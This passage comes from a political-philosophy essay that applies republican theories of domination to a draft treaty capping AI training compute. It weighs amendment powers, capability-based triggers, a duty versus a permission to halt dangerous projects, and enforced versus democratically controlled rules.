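Another way to keep the limit stable is to stop the progress. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, and Barnett also thinks that governments would have to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He classes progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, presumably because discoveries can't be unlearned. But the draft's research rules also cover teaching and publishing, so they restrict communication, one of Pettit's basic liberties. Officials would have to judge whether research would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which leaves them far more discretion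 than a numerical limit does. The ban would therefore make the limit more stable, but it would also add a much less clear rule. Scher and colleagues still expect some progress under the ban, so their technical body would keep testing new models to see whether the limits needed to change.

A rule that nobody can change will therefore stop protecting people, possibly within a few years. If someone can change it, people are subject to that person's decisions about the limit. Pettit calls this discretionary power, and Lovett now thinks it always involves some domination.

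The draft lets the Director-General change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council can also rewrite the treaty by agreement among its members. Other countries may send it recommendations, which it need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. Any country may leave with a year's notice, but it must first give up its large clusters of AI chips. After it leaves, the remaining members may still use force against a dangerous project on its territory.

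Between the United States and China, this arrangement works rather like enforced rules, since neither can change anything without the other. For everyone else it is much closer to announced rules, because the two can make any change they agree on. Scher and colleagues say that the need for consensus makes the treaty resistant to pressure to relax the limits. But it also makes outdated limits harder to replace. If a new method made 10^23 operations dangerous and the Director-General lowered the limit to match, a single veto would bring back the old, unsafe limit after thirty days.

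### Could a goal replace the number?

Lovett's first test allows goals as well as rules, so the halting actor might avoid constant amendments by replacing the number with a goal that new methods would not make obsolete, such as preventing AI catastrophes with as little disruption as possible.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also point out that treaties often use numbers to prevent arguments over the meaning of words, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

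Outsiders would also struggle to hold the actor to its goal. With the US Federal Reserve, Lovett's example, people can roughly judge the bank's performance from monthly figures for prices and employment, even if they dispute how much the bank contributed. When an actor halts a training run, nobody finds out what the model would have done. If no catastrophe follows, the actor may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. An actor that was overcautious or settling a grudge could therefore still cite the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of success.

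A goal would therefore replace a power to amend with a much wider power to judge cases. It could still help govern the amendments. Suppose the charter let the actor lower the limit only if independent testers found that a model trained with less computation than the limit could already do specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Outsiders could check this, because the model would exist and others could test it again. Developers would know what kind of evidence might change the limit and could watch for it.

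Such a trigger would have to act on abilities well short of dangerous ones. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments may never be able to verify that its owners have deleted every copy. How far short is another judgement about risk, and test results can also be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds. Still, the actor would have to persuade independent testers before it could impose a limit, and it could not do so for every limit it might want.

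### Permission to halt and a duty to halt

The sample rule commits the actor to stop anyone who exceeds the limit. If the rule only permitted the actor to stop them, developers below the limit would be just as safe, but the actor could choose which of those above it to stop. Even with a clear limit, it could stop one company and overlook another, or threaten to stop both until one of them did it a favour.

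People who rely on the actor would lose more, because permission to act does not guarantee that it will. The draft treaty leaves them in this position when the danger comes from abroad. Each member must prevent dangerous AI development on its own territory, but if another state is developing it, a member "may undertake" protective actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes. The draft encourages but does not require members to help detect dangerous projects outside the coalition. Suppose a small member state learns that a country outside the coalition is building a superintelligence. The small state may bomb the data centre, but that permission is of little use if it has no bombers. The United States and China have bombers and the same permission, but no duty to act.

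Does this leave the small state dominated? The philosopher Tom O'Shea, who has applied republican theory to the lives of disabled people, regards an arbitrary power to withhold help as a source of domination. We can see why in the case of a man who cannot get out of bed without a particular carer. She never threatens him or touches his belongings, but she can decide each morning whether to come. He will probably laugh at her jokes and avoid complaining when she is late. He behaves much like the slave who studies his master's moods, and for much the same reason.

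The obvious reply is that failing to help is not interference, at least in Pettit's sense. The carer who stays at home takes no option away from the man, who could not get up by himself anyway, and the actor that ignores a reckless project takes none away either. If withholding help were enough for domination, every surgeon would dominate every patient she might decline to treat, and anyone with money would dominate anyone who could use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of difficulty "cheap domination". If domination is an unavoidable part of social life, it makes little sense to complain about it.

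This reply succeeds against the broad claim but is weaker against the halting actor. Most patients can find another surgeon, while the people who rely on the actor have no alternative. The actor may also have caused this. If it stops other countries from building the powerful AI they would need to protect themselves, refusing to protect them afterwards is more than a failure to help.

Pettit counted some omissions as interference. In *Republicanism*, he argued that a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the customer. She can normally expect to buy medicine at a pharmacy, so the refusal makes her options worse than they would ordinarily be. On this reasoning, whether a refusal to halt a dangerous AI project counts as interference depends on what people can normally expect. When the actor first acquires its power, nobody may be entitled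 to expect anything of it. But once it has stopped every dangerous project for ten years and other governments have closed their own monitoring agencies, a refusal would take away protection that people had come to rely on.

A published duty to halt a project also helps to distinguish a threat from an offer. If the actor tells a country, "Give us your port and we will stop the project next door", it may describe this as offering a service for a price. But if its published rule already obliges it to stop the project, it is threatening to withhold what it owes. The duty makes refusal a breach that a tribunal can punish, and it leaves the actor with no service to sell.

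However, a duty is harder to write than a permission. A literal duty to stop every run above the limit would require the actor to attack a nuclear-armed state over a trivial breach. Scher and colleagues have good reason to require that force be proportionate and a last resort. A better rule might require the actor to respond to every breach, starting with a warning and sanctions, and to justify to the tribunal any decision not to go further. The people at risk could then challenge that decision. The actor would keep some discretion over how to act, but much less over whom to protect.

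The word "shall" may not be enough to create such a duty. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales of Castle Rock, Colorado, had a restraining order against her husband, and state law said that police "shall" arrest people who violate such orders. He took their three daughters. She called the police repeatedly that night, they did little, and he killed the girls. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law had not given her a right to have the police enforce the order, partly because American police have traditionally had discretion over when to make arrests. If judges can read "shall" this way, people who rely on a halting actor need a charter that states who can bring a claim when the actor fails to act, and what happens to the actor if the claim succeeds.

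### Enforced rules against controlled rules

Suppose an enforced arrangement and a controlled one have the same rules, including a duty to halt, and equally strong tribunals. The only difference is whether the people affected share control over writing, interpreting and changing the rules.

By Lovett's first test, the two still differ little, because a charter that ties amendments to independent tests would constrain the power to amend under either. Controlled rules might even do worse if their supporters took control too literally and let the public vote on individual cases. A laboratory could not plan around a worldwide vote on, for example, whether its older model's work should count towards the limit.

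Pettit's theory does not require such ballots, but it does require popular control, which enforced rules alone do not provide. People living near a dangerous project could show that the tribunal had misread the duty to halt, and the judges could still keep their interpretation.

On Pettit's account, this difference also affects what people may do when they lose. He argues that citizens who object to the laws of a legitimate state should contest them only within the system, including by voting, litigation, protest and civil disobedience. So a laboratory that loses a vote under controlled rules should campaign for another vote. Under enforced rules, which Pettit would consider illegitimate, it could justifiably try to replace the whole arrangement, unless that would leave the world unprotected. Either way, it would still have reason to obey a fair limit in the meantime, because Pettit bases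 the duty to obey the law mainly on the fairness of the laws, not the legitimacy of the state.

On Lovett's later view, the power to amend the rules dominates people under both arrangements, and what matters is how much. Someone who wanted to change the limit for corrupt reasons would have to win over the actor and a few judges under enforced rules, but an electorate of billions or its representatives under controlled rules, which is much harder to do in secret. But a national democracy also has a political culture that makes some proposals unthinkable, and Effert reports that Lovett sees no such culture shared by the whole world. Lovett doubts that anyone could create one except through imperialism, unless it arose by itself, so he favours keeping a world of separate states. Both controlled and enforced rules would therefore need strong written restrictions on amendments in place of a shared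 political culture.

Arnold and Harris would ask which arrangement more reliably kept the limit in line with the public's interests as methods improved. A small expert tribunal might adjust the limit faster, but a public that could remove lazy or corrupt experts might get it adjusted more honestly. Kolodny would focus more on the officials who grant exemptions and decide which breaches to pursue, because having that much discretion over people makes someone look like their superior. His conditions favour controlled rules, although he does not insist on equal influence.

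Under any of these accounts, the hardest choice is how easy the rules should be to amend, because the two groups under the actor's power want different things. Developers need notice before the limit falls, or they may spend a billion dollars on a run that the actor then forbids. The people who rely on the actor need the limit to fall as soon as a new method makes smaller runs dangerous. The draft treaty's thirty-day emergency power is a sensible compromise. It would fit either arrangement if the tribunal had to confirm the change under enforced rules, and representatives of both groups had to confirm it under controlled rules. If those representatives let a dangerously high limit return after thirty days, the people who had relied on them could vote them out.
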